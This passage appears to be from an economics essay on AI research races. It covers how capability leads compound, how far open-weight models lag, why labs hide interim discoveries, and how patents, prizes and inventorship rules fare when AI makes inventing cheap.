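Suppose the loop is strong and two labs follow exactly the same path, one of them three months behind the other. The lead stays at three months, but the gap in capability grows because the leader makes more progress in each three-month period than in the one before.

Gan's model of AI development gives an idea of the size of the effect. It measures capability from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive along the way, and a lab going at full speed takes 18 months. Applying Gan's equations to a leader and an identical follower gives these levels:

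| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast, but they show how a lead can look harmless for a year and then become enormous, even if it stays the same length in time.

The follower in the table also gets its chips three months late. If both labs have the same computing power on any given date, the follower reaches each level with more chips than the leader had at that level. It then finishes only about 1.1 months behind, so the lead shrinks even though the loop is running at full strength.

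For the lead in months to grow, the leader needs something that the follower lacks. The obvious one is computing power, since a lab with more customers can afford more chips. In Gan's calibration, a lab that puts half as much computing power into research takes 22.1 months instead of 18, so it finishes about four months behind a rival that started at the same time. Data from customers could also widen the lead. Secrecy would too if the leader could read the follower's findings while hiding its own.

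The widening gap also affects premise 2. Customers care more about what a model can do than about when its developer reached a milestone. If progress becomes twice as fast, a month's lead represents twice as much capability, and it may be reasonable to double κ from 0.075 to 0.15. A three-month lead would then give a 61% chance of winning instead of 56%. So faster progress could make the contest more winner-take-all even if no developer's lead got longer.

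### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured leads in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A lag of this kind gets a day longer every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Lags at release are therefore easier to compare, and they show no steady increase since 2024:

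| Model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Mozilla got a similar result by comparing the length of the tasks that models could finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but the length of task they could finish was doubling faster, every 3.9 months compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla also cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found an average gap of about four months.

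If κ is 0.075, a developer 93 days ahead would have only a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, and one 177 days ahead would have a 61% chance. Leads this short make the strong form of premise 2 hard to defend. They also count against the idea that leads measured in months have already begun to grow.

The gap in capability may still be growing. If frontier models now improve twice as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025, a three-month lag today represents about the same gap in capability as a six-month lag did then. Benchmarks may not capture this well. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using a fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Raschka used an index intended for comparisons over time, but the choice of tests still matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model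 capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Lags can also be short without the lead changing often. According to Raschka, the first closed models to match Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both Anthropic's, and an Anthropic model had the highest score on 3 December. Other labs may have led in between. The comparison with open weights provides little evidence of how far apart Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, and their models may be separated by only weeks.

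### How followers catch up

Followers can often progress faster than the leader did because they don't have to discover everything themselves. Sometimes it is enough for a lab to see a rival's model solve a new kind of problem, because it then knows the problem is solvable and can concentrate on how. Papers provide more detail, and capable models can now help fill in what the papers leave out.

Staff who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, including which approaches failed. This can save a developer that is behind many expensive experiments. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

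Theft could close a gap more abruptly. A model's weights are a file, and whoever copies the file has the model without paying to train it. The thief would still need a lot of computing power to match the developer's scale of research with it, and would fall behind again unless they could improve the model or steal the next one.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This requires only the access that any customer has, although developers may forbid the practice and try to block it. Distillation can bring a follower closer to the model it copies, but it helps much less with overtaking the leader.

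These methods work best against a lead in ideas. They don't provide chips, so they would do little against a lab that was ahead because it could run ten times as many experiments.

Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use, and labs have stronger ones in-house. Mowshowitz notes that if METR's data included only public models, one could argue that progress at Anthropic had jumped once and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding recent internal models helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

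Public release dates can understate a developer's lead. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own after one month. If the releases are three months apart, the leader is actually six months ahead. If the follower waits longer than the leader, release dates overstate the lead. A leader that automates its research has more reason to wait, partly because rivals can't distil a model they have no access to.

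## Why racing firms hide their interim discoveries

Ideas are the easiest advantage for followers to match, so a lab that is ahead because of its ideas has good reason to keep its interim discoveries secret. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that hiding a finding benefits a lab more than patenting or publishing it. That isn't obvious, because a lab that hides a method also gives up whatever its rivals would have paid to use it.

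### The trouble with selling an idea

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the classic explanation of why inventors struggle to collect that money. By the time buyers know enough to value an idea, they have "in effect acquired it without cost". A start-up that has found a way to halve the cost of training a model could refuse to explain it until a large lab paid, but the lab would then have to guess what it was buying. Arrow thought such a buyer might base its offer on the average value of similar past ideas, which would mean low offers for the best ones.

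Once an inventor sells an idea, the buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and sell it to others. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, an inventor can keep a monopoly only by using the information privately. Even then, some of the information gets out, because using an idea in production reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other firms. The inventor may also lack the means to exploit the idea. For example, a start-up with a better training method may not have the chips to train a frontier model.

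*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors failed to form because entrepreneurs feared imitation.

### Why the biggest inventions stay secret

A patent only partly solves Arrow's problem. The inventor can sue anyone who uses the idea without paying, but a court may find the patent invalid or award modest damages, and rivals can often design around it. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, worked out what an inventor should do when patents give only partial protection.

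In their model, an inventor privately discovers a cheaper way to make a product that a competitor also sells. The inventor decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. The competitor then either copies what it has seen and risks paying damages, or stays with the old method. Revealing something can help the inventor, because a competitor that learns how low the inventor's costs are will expect it to produce a lot, and will cut its own production.

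Suppose the product sells for $100 and a competitor that copies the inventor's new method has a 50% chance of having to pay a 10% royalty, for an expected cost of $5 a unit. If the method saves $2 a unit, copying isn't worth the risk, so the inventor can safely patent the method and reveal all of it. If the method saves $30 a unit, the competitor will copy whatever it can.

Anton and Yao found that inventors patent medium-sized inventions but keep part of each one secret. Competitors copy the part they can see, and the damages they expect to pay work much like a licence fee. For the largest inventions, if legal protection is weak enough, the inventor doesn't patent and relies mainly on secrecy.

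Anton and Yao cite a survey from 2000 in which US firms considered secrecy more important than patents for profiting from their inventions. An earlier study of 48 innovations found that competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented ones within four years.

Legal protection is likely to be especially weak for training methods. Anton and Yao point out that it can be hard to detect when a firm infringes a process patent. A lab that used a rival's patented training method would do so inside its own data centre and sell only the finished model. Outsiders might never learn from the model how it was trained.

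The basic version of their model leaves out two things that matter in a race. The competitor does no research, so it can't find the method independently, and the inventor can't offer it a licence.

### A race with a hidden shortcut

In Kim and Poggi's (2025) *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed receives a fixed reward. Each firm can develop the product directly with an old technology, or first do research to find a new technology that would make development faster. Kim and Poggi give the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Some companies used viral vectors, which had already been used in earlier outbreaks, while others worked on mRNA, which needed more research but then allowed faster development.

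A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence. The rival learns from the patent application that it is behind. If it turns the licence down, it can stop its research and put all its resources into the old technology, so the patent holder can charge at most what the rival would gain by taking the licence instead.

The firm can also conceal its discovery. The rival may then spend months looking for something the firm already has. If the rival finds it and applies for a patent, the firm can rely on a prior-use defence, the right to keep using a method it already had when someone else patented it.

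In a simplified case, a firm using the old technology has a discovery rate of 1 a year, so it takes a year on average to develop the product. With the new technology the rate is 2, so development takes six months on average. The rate for finding the new technology is 3.5, so finding it takes about three and a half months on average. Each firm pays running costs of 20 a year until the race ends, and the prior-use defence always succeeds. Firm A has just found the new technology. Firm B hasn't, and will keep looking for it as long as it doesn't know about A's discovery.

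Suppose the reward is 100. If A patents and licenses the technology, both firms use it, and the race lasts three more months on average. Each firm has an even chance of winning and pays 5 in running costs, so each expects 45 before any licence fee. If B refuses the licence, it has a one-in-three chance of winning a four-month race, which is worth 26.7 after running costs. B will therefore pay up to 18.3 for the licence, which brings A's expected payoff up to 63.3.

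If A hides the technology, it has a 36% chance of finishing the product before B finds the technology too. Otherwise the firms race on equal terms, and each has an expected payoff of 45 from then on. A's expected payoff from hiding is therefore 61.4 after running costs, which is less than it would get by patenting.

With a reward of 1,000, firm A gets about 663 from patenting and licensing its discovery and 675 from hiding it, so it prefers to hide it. A switches from licensing to secrecy at a reward of 230.

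Secrecy delays the product because B spends time on research it could have skipped if A had shared its discovery. The average wait grows from 3 months to 4.1, which adds 3.6 to the two firms' combined running costs, whatever the size of the reward. But B also makes worse decisions when it knows less, and A gains more from those mistakes when the reward is larger. Not knowing about A's discovery costs B 1.7 when the reward is 100 and 15.3 when it is 1,000.

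Kim and Poggi conclude that very high rewards can slow innovation down. If the reward is too low, nobody does the research. Moderate rewards encourage firms to do it and share the results, but if rewards rise beyond a certain point, firms start to hide what they find. Firms would patent only some of the time when the reward is between the levels at which they share everything and hide everything.

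Hiding works here only because firm B can't see what firm A has found. When Kim and Poggi let the firms observe each other's discoveries, the first firm to find a patentable technology always applied for a patent.

### What cheaper research does in this race

Changing the numbers in the example shows that cheaper research can push A in either direction.

| | A patents and licenses | A hides |
|---|---|---|
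| Reward 100, running costs 20 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Reward 1,000, running costs 20 | 663.3 | 675.0 |
| Reward 100, running costs 2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Reward 1,000, running costs 20, research twice as fast | 663.3 | 605.0 |
| Reward 1,000, running costs 20, no prior-use defence | 663.3 | 567.9 |

Cutting running costs to a tenth has the same effect on A's choice as raising the reward tenfold. The delay caused by secrecy costs A less, while B's mistakes stay almost as valuable to A. With a reward of 100, A starts to hide its discovery once running costs fall below about 8.7 a year. This supports premise 4 even if the stakes of the race don't rise.

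But AI might also help B find the technology sooner. If B's research is twice as fast, hiding gives A only 605 when the reward is 1,000. Once the research rate reaches 4, patenting is better for A than hiding at any reward. At that speed, B does at least as well by looking for the new technology as by returning to the old one, so A gains nothing by hiding its discovery from B.

The outcome depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. If research and product development both become ten times faster at the same yearly cost, B finds the technology sooner, but A also finishes the product sooner. The net effect is that every step costs less, which favours secrecy. If research speeds up but development still has to wait for chips or clinical trials, B will probably find the technology before A can make much use of it.

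Whether A should hide also depends on the prior-use defence, without which B could find the technology second, patent it, and charge A for using its own discovery. When the reward is 1,000, hiding is better for A only if the defence succeeds at least 89% of the time. US law offers the defence only to a firm that was using the method commercially at least a year before the rival applied for its patent, and a year is a long time in AI research.

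All of this assumes that patents can be enforced. Kim and Poggi also give the patent holder all the bargaining power, so A collects the highest licence fee that B would accept. If A couldn't enforce a patent, B would use the technology for free, and revealing it would leave A with 45 when the reward is 100 and 495 when it is 1,000. Hiding would be better in both cases. Unenforceable patents may be the more realistic assumption for training methods, even setting aside whether anyone can patent an invention made largely by AI.

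Kim and Poggi's race also has only two firms, a single interim discovery and a fixed research capacity. If A had five rivals searching independently, one of them would find the technology in about a fifth of the time a single rival would take, although that firm might hide it too. In the model, discoveries never leak, whereas Arrow expected ideas to escape through use and through staff who change jobs.

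### Disclosing too early

A firm can work on a discovery in secret and patent an improved version later. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) studies how long firms wait.

In the basic model, firms make a breakthrough in private and then improve it, with each month adding less value than the last. The first firm to patent ends the race. A firm that waits can patent a more valuable invention, but it risks another firm patenting first.

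In this model, stronger patents can make firms patent less often. Stronger patents raise the value of patenting today, but also the value of patenting a better invention next year. When the second effect is larger, firms wait longer to patent.

Fear of pre-emption has the opposite effect. A firm may patent an invention before developing it properly because it worries that a rival will get there first. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted an extended version of the model to summary statistics from the US seed industry in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took, and that firms' patented inventions had only 62% of their potential social value.

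Weaker patents helped in this exercise, mostly by reducing the number of competitors. When patents were so weak that only two of the four firms could stay in the industry, the social value of the inventions rose by 46%. Weakening patents without losing any profitable firms raised it by only 5%. These estimates depend on how quickly a new seed variety becomes more valuable with further work. Hopenhayn and Squintani couldn't observe this, so they inferred it from the length of research and its rate of return.

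More rivals can lead to earlier disclosure, which is the important point for premise 4. Cheap research attracts rivals mainly in fields that are also cheap to enter. If the first firm to make a claim in such a field gets the reward, cheap research may lead firms to rush out half-finished results instead of keeping them secret.

Early disclosure can also be wasteful. In *Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce*, Koo, Yang and Wright (2025) consider an interim discovery that needs a further idea and expensive development. If the discovery is patented, other firms learn about it, and too many of them may enter the same final stage. Secrecy limits the number of competitors, so it can be better for society when the final stage is costly and the missing idea is common. A patent can be better when the missing idea is rare, because the few people who might have it learn about the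 discovery. If AI makes good ideas more common, it strengthens the case for tolerating some secrecy about interim discoveries, at least where the final stage remains expensive.

### Cheap research and cheap release

In *Research Races*, Llambias and Murphy (2026) separate the cost of making a discovery from the cost of releasing it, which can mean patenting it, publishing it, or bringing it to market. AI can lower both costs, and they find that the two reductions have opposite effects on disclosure.

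In the model, two firms can work on a large project that requires two breakthroughs, or on small improvements that need only one and face no competition. A firm that makes the first breakthrough on the large project can release it immediately and collect a payment, but its rival can then start on the second without having made the first. The firm can instead wait and release both together. This gives the rival no help, but the rival may make the first breakthrough independently and claim the payment.

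When research becomes cheaper, firms invest more, favour the large project and tend to keep the first breakthrough secret. A firm can protect its lead by working faster, so it has less need for an early patent.

When release becomes cheaper, firms prefer small improvements and release large projects in pieces. Combining two breakthroughs into one release saves a firm 10 if each release costs 10, but only 1 if each costs 1, so at the lower cost the firm has little reason to delay collecting the first payment. Early release can also stop a project halfway. Once the first breakthrough is released, the second may be worth less than a small improvement, and both firms then move on to something else.

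Llambias and Murphy use news publishing to illustrate the effects of cheap release. Online publication costs almost nothing, so outlets have more reason to run simple, repeatable stories and to publish complicated ones before they finish checking them. Cheaper copying makes this worse because copiers go after the most valuable stories first, which encourages outlets to break those stories into smaller pieces. Splitting a story no longer protects it once the pieces are also worth copying.

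Llambias and Murphy expect AI-assisted programming and better mathematical algorithms, among other changes, to lead firms towards deeper projects. They expect automated legal tools to have the opposite effect, because these lower the cost of release. A company that uses AI for both research and patent applications therefore faces both pressures.

In the main version of the model, each firm knows when the other has made a breakthrough, but not how it works. Llambias and Murphy also examine a version in which breakthroughs are hidden, and report that the main forces remain. Firms in the model can't license a discovery to each other, and nobody can steal one before its release. The predictions are still untested, and Llambias and Murphy suggest testing them by comparing countries with different patent fees and research subsidies.

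### Training methods, drug candidates and proofs

For training methods, cheaper research should matter more than cheaper release. Writing up a method was already cheap compared with training a frontier model, so lowering that cost further changes little. A lab profits from a better training method mainly by using it to build its next model. Publishing the method brings in little money and lets rivals use it without paying. If a lab earns almost nothing by releasing an interim discovery, Llambias and Murphy's reasoning favours holding it back even when release is free.

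This is where premise 4 is strongest. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment fit it, although labs do publish some capability findings for other reasons.

It is harder to predict whether firms will hide drug candidates. Llambias and Murphy note that genome sequencing and gene editing have made early drug research much cheaper, while clinical trials remain slow and expensive. The median cost of a pivotal trial for new drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016 was about $19 million, and some trials cost more than $300 million. Their model therefore predicts that drug companies will take their projects further before releasing anything. Competitors can analyse a drug once it is on sale, so the companies can't rely on secrecy forever and will usually want a patent.

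Some drug companies have recently become more secretive. According to The Currency's *U.S. Biotechs Are Keeping More Secrets to Beat Copycats in China*, a cancer-drug company called Breakthru Medicine won't pitch to venture-capital firms and hasn't presented its work at academic conferences. It raises money only from universities and a few wealthy people it trusts. The company faces Arrow's problem, and it gives up most possible investors to avoid telling them what it is working on. Fierce Biotech's *How did they get there first* describes longer periods of secrecy and some misdirection as ways for drug developers to stay ahead.

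PharmaVoice reports that companies are worried about Chinese competitors, who quickly replicate early science and can move drugs through trials as much as 50% to 70% faster than in the United States. Cheap research may therefore not be the main reason for the companies' secrecy. Their concern is closer to Anton and Yao's account, in which companies keep valuable inventions secret because they are easy to imitate. The reports cover only a few companies, so they provide little evidence of how common such secrecy has become.

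Secrecy can hurt the company that practises it. A drug company that stays away from conferences, for example, may miss criticism that would have saved it from an expensive failed trial. *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Gans, 2026) compares testing a new venture quietly with testing it in public. Quiet testing only delays competitors, and if public tests are better at exposing bad ideas, a quiet tester is more likely to launch something that doesn't work. Gans finds that quiet testing can still be the best choice when the head start is valuable enough, and that entrepreneurs may become more secretive as they grow more confident.

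Mathematicians have good reason to release proofs early. Hardly anyone sells theorems, so a mathematician gains little by keeping a finished proof private, and posting it online takes almost no effort. A partial result can also earn credit before the full proof is ready. OpenAI found errors in its mathematics manuscripts just after publishing them, which fits Llambias and Murphy's prediction of quick release with less checking. However, three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of carelessness.

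Interim discoveries in mathematics can still be worth hiding. Someone who has proved the key step towards a famous theorem may keep quiet for fear that another person, or another person's AI, will finish the proof first. Automated research makes that fear more reasonable, but it also shortens the time they would need to keep quiet. OpenAI published its proofs but kept the model that found them, which is worth far more to the company than the proofs because it can be used for further research.

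### How long a secret lasts

A firm gains less from keeping any of these secrets if its competitors soon make the same discovery themselves. The Claude model quickly reproduced some of OpenAI's August results, which is weak evidence that AI systems from competing labs tend to find similar methods. If they do, a lab that hides a training technique may stay ahead for only weeks instead of years.

A firm that can't enforce a patent does better by hiding a discovery than by giving it away, even if faster research lets its rival rediscover it sooner. In Kim and Poggi's race with a reward of 1,000, a firm that gives its discovery away expects 495. A firm that hides it expects 675 at the original research rate, 605 if its rival's research is twice as fast, and 522 if it is ten times as fast. Faster rediscovery removes most of the gain from hiding but never makes giving the discovery away more profitable,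 so a firm would need another reason to publish, such as credit or the wish to attract researchers.

AI could also make it easier to sell a secret. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where outsiders can't read or alter what happens. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which assesses it, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the system releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either declines, it deletes everything, so the buyer doesn't get the idea. Stephenson and colleagues compare this to an unbreakable non-disclosure agreement.

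In the model, the seller receives what it could have earned alone plus half of the gain from the deal. If an idea is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment and $4 million without it, the price is $7 million. The agents don't have to be perfect, because the buyer can cap what its agent may spend, the seller's agent can reject low offers, and most of the benefit remains even when the agents make frequent mistakes.

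The hardware is a more serious weakness, because attackers do sometimes break into such systems. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that a group of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider has a 50% chance of detection and would lose $10 million if anyone in the group were caught, a single provider can be trusted with an idea worth up to $10 million. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to $210 million. The calculation treats the chances of detection as independent, so a flaw shared by every provider's chips could undo much of this protection.

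The buyer's agent must also be able to judge the idea. It might check a proof in minutes, but testing whether a new training method works at frontier scale could take a large, expensive training run. The hardware also doesn't stop the buyer from passing the idea on after the sale.

Just by inviting a direct rival to negotiate, a lab reveals that it has a discovery to sell. In the example with a reward of 1,000, that knowledge alone is worth 15.3 to B, because B can then stop looking for the new technology and return to the old one. Secure hardware would therefore be more useful to a start-up that wants to sell its idea to an investor than to two labs racing each other.

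## Patents and prizes when inventing costs little

A lab that sells a secret privately still keeps it from everyone except the buyer. Patents and prizes pay inventors while letting the public learn what the inventors found. Economists developed the case for each when inventing was expensive, and much of that case depends on the high cost.

### The patent bargain and its alternatives

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. International trade rules require a patent term of at least twenty years from filing. The monopoly raises prices for buyers, and some people who would have paid what the invention costs to produce go without it.

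Patents are attractive because the government needs to know little to grant them. An examiner checks that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, but doesn't have to decide what it is worth, since a patent earns nothing if nobody wants the invention.

With a prize, everyone can use the invention at once, but someone has to decide how much to pay. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents and prizes with research contracts, in which the government pays for the work. *Prizes vs Patents*, a review of this literature, treats Wright's comparison as a problem of information. Researchers often know more than the government about what a project could be worth, and patents use that knowledge because researchers avoid projects they don't expect to sell. If the government knows the value just as well, a prize can encourage research equally well without creating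 a monopoly.

In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Michael Kremer proposed using auctions to estimate what a patent is worth. The government would auction each new patent, but it would usually buy the patent itself and let everyone use the invention. The highest bidder would get the patent just often enough to give bidders a reason to bid honestly. The government would pay the inventor the auction value times a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. An earlier version, *Patent Buy-Outs* (Kremer, 1997), put the markup at a factor of perhaps two and warned about collusion, since an inventor could ask a friend to bid far too much, knowing that the friend would rarely have to pay.

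Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) found that letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent works better in their model than offering patents alone. Suppose the government knows only that a patent is worth between 2,000 and 10,000. If it offers a reward slightly above 2,000, inventors whose patents are worth less than the reward accept it, and everyone can use their inventions. The others keep their patents and are no worse off.

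A government could also wait to see how well an invention sells before setting the payment. An inventor might then inflate the sales figures, but *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* presents a model in which buyouts can still work.

| Method | What the government has to know |
|---|---|
| Patent | Whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious |
| Prize announced in advance | What the invention would be worth, and how to recognise success |
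| Research contract | Who can do the work, and what it should cost |
| Kremer's buyout | The usual ratio of social to private value, and that the bids are honest |
| Choice of reward or patent | Roughly the lowest value the patent could have |

Of these methods, only the research contract requires the government to know what an invention cost to make. The others do without this information, which was a strength when most inventions were expensive but becomes a weakness when some cost almost nothing, because the reward stays the same.

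### A twenty-year patent on a cheap invention

Suppose a patent earns its owner 100 a year and costs buyers a further 50 a year in lost use. The table ignores interest.

| | Inventing costs 500 | Inventing costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly needed to repay the inventor | 5 years | 6 months |
| Lost use over that time | 250 | 25 |
| Profit from a 20-year patent | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lost use over 20 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
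| Equal rivals the patent can support | 4 | 40 |
| Spending on duplicate work | 1,500 | 1,950 |

With forty equal rivals, each has a one-in-forty chance of winning 2,000, so its expected winnings equal the 50 it spends. If any one of them would have succeeded alone, the other thirty-nine add nothing. The rivals spend 2,000 in total at either cost of inventing, but at the lower cost almost all of it is unnecessary.

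Forty is an upper limit, because some rivals would stay out if they expected many others to enter, and not all parallel work is wasted. But the basic race also used up most of the saving from cheaper research.

A six-month patent would solve the problem for this invention, but it would be far too short for one that cost 500. The patent office can't easily tell the two kinds of invention apart.

De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, argues that the low cost of inventing matters more than whether the law should recognise a machine as an inventor. When AI can produce many candidate inventions cheaply, patents risk becoming windfalls and may give owners broad rights over things that would have appeared anyway. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product is still very expensive.

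Patent law already has a partial remedy, because it excludes inventions that would be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2024), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, expect examiners to start assuming that this person has access to AI. An invention that any competent user of a standard model could have produced for $50 would then fail the test. Inventors who don't use AI would also face this higher bar. It could be hard to apply, because examiners would have to judge whether an ordinary AI system, and not just the one used, could have found the invention.

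### What a patent still pays for

De Rassenfosse and his co-authors assume in their main analysis that a machine invents on its own at no cost, and they still find an "uneasy case" for patents.

One reason is that inventing is often only a small part of the expense. If the invention in the example needs another 1,000 for development and testing, its owner needs ten and a half years of monopoly, even though the idea cost 50. Without protection, a competitor could wait for someone else to pay for the development and then copy the product.

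Evidence for exclusive rights comes from US government research before 1980, when the government usually kept its patents and licensed them to anyone who asked. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30% of the patents where the government had let companies keep the rights. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exclusive rights, since companies would have been more likely to claim inventions they already meant to use.

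Expensive development also doesn't stop companies from racing to invent. The winner of the twenty-year patent would have 1,000 left after paying for development, so up to twenty rivals could find it worthwhile to spend 50 each on the idea. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest a radical alternative if AI ever makes every feasible invention easy to find. The government could auction the right to develop each one, as it does with radio frequencies. In the example, companies would bid up to 1,000 for the right, and the public would receive money that rivals would otherwise spend on duplicate inventing.

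Another reason to keep patents is that they require inventors to disclose their inventions. A company that can't protect an invention may keep it secret, which also makes it harder to sell because potential buyers don't know it exists. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found licensing deals happened sooner after the US patent office began publishing applications before granting patents. They think disclosure could become more important if AI companies specialise in inventing and leave development to others.

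Somebody also has to pay for the invention machine. Suppose it costs 100,000 to build, each invention costs another 50, and a monopoly on an invention earns 100 a year. If the machine produces 1,000 inventions, each has to earn 150 to cover the total cost, which takes a year and a half of monopoly. If it produces only 100, each has to earn 1,050, which takes ten and a half years. So patents may still be needed even when each additional invention costs little.

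This argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Frontier labs already earn tens of billions of dollars by selling access to their models, and they would probably have built them even if nobody could patent what the models invent. The argument is stronger for a specialised system, such as one that only designs batteries, whose owner has nothing else to sell.

Allowing patents on everything a machine invents would create other problems. The machine's owner could collect so many patents that competitors struggled to make anything without infringing one. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest charging a company higher fees as it accumulates patents, or granting weaker patents more quickly for inventions by certified machines. Patent offices could also fall far behind. When gene sequencing became easier in the 1990s, the US office estimated that a single examiner would need more than 90 years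 to work through its applications on DNA fragments.

Companies can also become more open when inventing costs little, because they give up little by sharing their ideas. A company that wants to stop rivals' patents from blocking its products could have AI generate huge numbers of inventions and publish them all. Nobody could then patent those inventions, and many similar ones would be too obvious to patent.

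### Companies that stop needing protection

A company that invents cheaply may profit without a patent. If competitors take a year to copy the invention in the example, the inventor earns 100 before they arrive, twice the 50 it spent. An invention that cost 500 would need a five-year lead to break even.

But a company that doesn't need a patent can still want one. The patent in the example is worth 2,000, so a company would go to considerable trouble to qualify for it. Because the law requires a human inventor, the company might hire scientists to do work that AI could have done.

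*Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) models a company deciding how much to rely on AI and how much on people, when the patent office sees only an imperfect signal of how much people contributed. In the model, if the office requires human work and patent protection is valuable enough, companies may stop using AI to invent.

If AI becomes cheap enough, however, the model allows the opposite result, where protection is no longer worth having. According to *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), from Purdue's Daniels School of Business, whether society should then abolish protection depends on whether human involvement is valuable in itself. If it is, protection can continue as a subsidy for employing people. The Purdue summary describes this as more plausible for music and books than for inventions, where buyers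 care mainly about quality.

### Who counts as the inventor

US law recognises only people as inventors. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses AI can still be the inventor, but only if they conceived the invention, which means they had a specific solution in mind and not just a goal or a research plan.

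This test is hard to meet in automated research, where AI systems may choose the experiments as well as run them. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reports advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody that specific instructions help meet the test. For example, a scientist could give a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tell it to find genes that satisfy certain conditions. A scientist who asked for every possible treatment in the data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

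The patent office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so the question may not come up until a competitor challenges the patent in court. The office's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and judges haven't yet ruled on its approach.

In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that a patent is invalid if it names the wrong inventors and the owner can't correct the error (Crowell & Moring, *Who Invented That?*, 2026). IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) applies the ruling to AI-assisted inventions whose records show plenty of human activity but don't establish who had the idea. The owner of such a patent may have no one to add as an inventor. Nixon Peabody warns that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people conceived.

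Japan has a similar rule. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents around the world on behalf of his AI system DABUS. A Japanese appeals court held in January 2025 that only inventions by people qualify for patents, and the country's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC. The appeals court left any change to the legislature, and AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* reports that a 2025 government programme proposed responding promptly with legislation.

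Patent rules that require a human inventor push companies towards secrecy. *AI-Generated Inventions*, a guide for applicants from the law firm Fox Rothschild, recommends considering trade secret protection, which doesn't require a human inventor, when nobody can show that a person conceived the invention. Companies already have reasons to keep training methods secret, and the risk that a patent would be invalid from the start adds another.

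Companies have been filing patents on AI-assisted discoveries and listing their human scientists as the inventors, according to R&D World. The law's immediate effect may therefore be a growing number of doubtful patents, which become easier to challenge as AI does more of the work.

Drug companies can't rely on secrecy for long, so they have a strong reason to keep a scientist closely involved and to document what that person contributed. US drug law also gives them some protection that doesn't depend on who invented the drug. For five years after approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the regulator generally can't approve generic copies that rely on the original company's trials.

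### Prizes for proofs, drugs and safety methods

A prize avoids the inventorship problem because a government can pay for a result without asking whether a person or a machine conceived it. Kremer's patent buyout lacks this advantage because the inventor needs a valid patent to sell. How well a prize works depends mainly on how easily the sponsor can recognise success and how much the winner still has to spend.

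A mathematical proof is close to ideal for a prize. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro contributed in January 2026 to disproving a conjecture that had been open for decades. The result also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The sponsor of a prize for such a result doesn't have to trust the entrant or understand the argument, but does have to state the problem correctly, since a proof of a badly worded version would also pass the check.

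Setting the amount of a prize is harder. Computing for OpenAI's August results cost an average of about $200 an attempt, so a $1 million prize would cover 5,000 attempts at that rate. Mathematicians would publish most proofs without a prize, so a small one might be enough to direct attention to a neglected problem.

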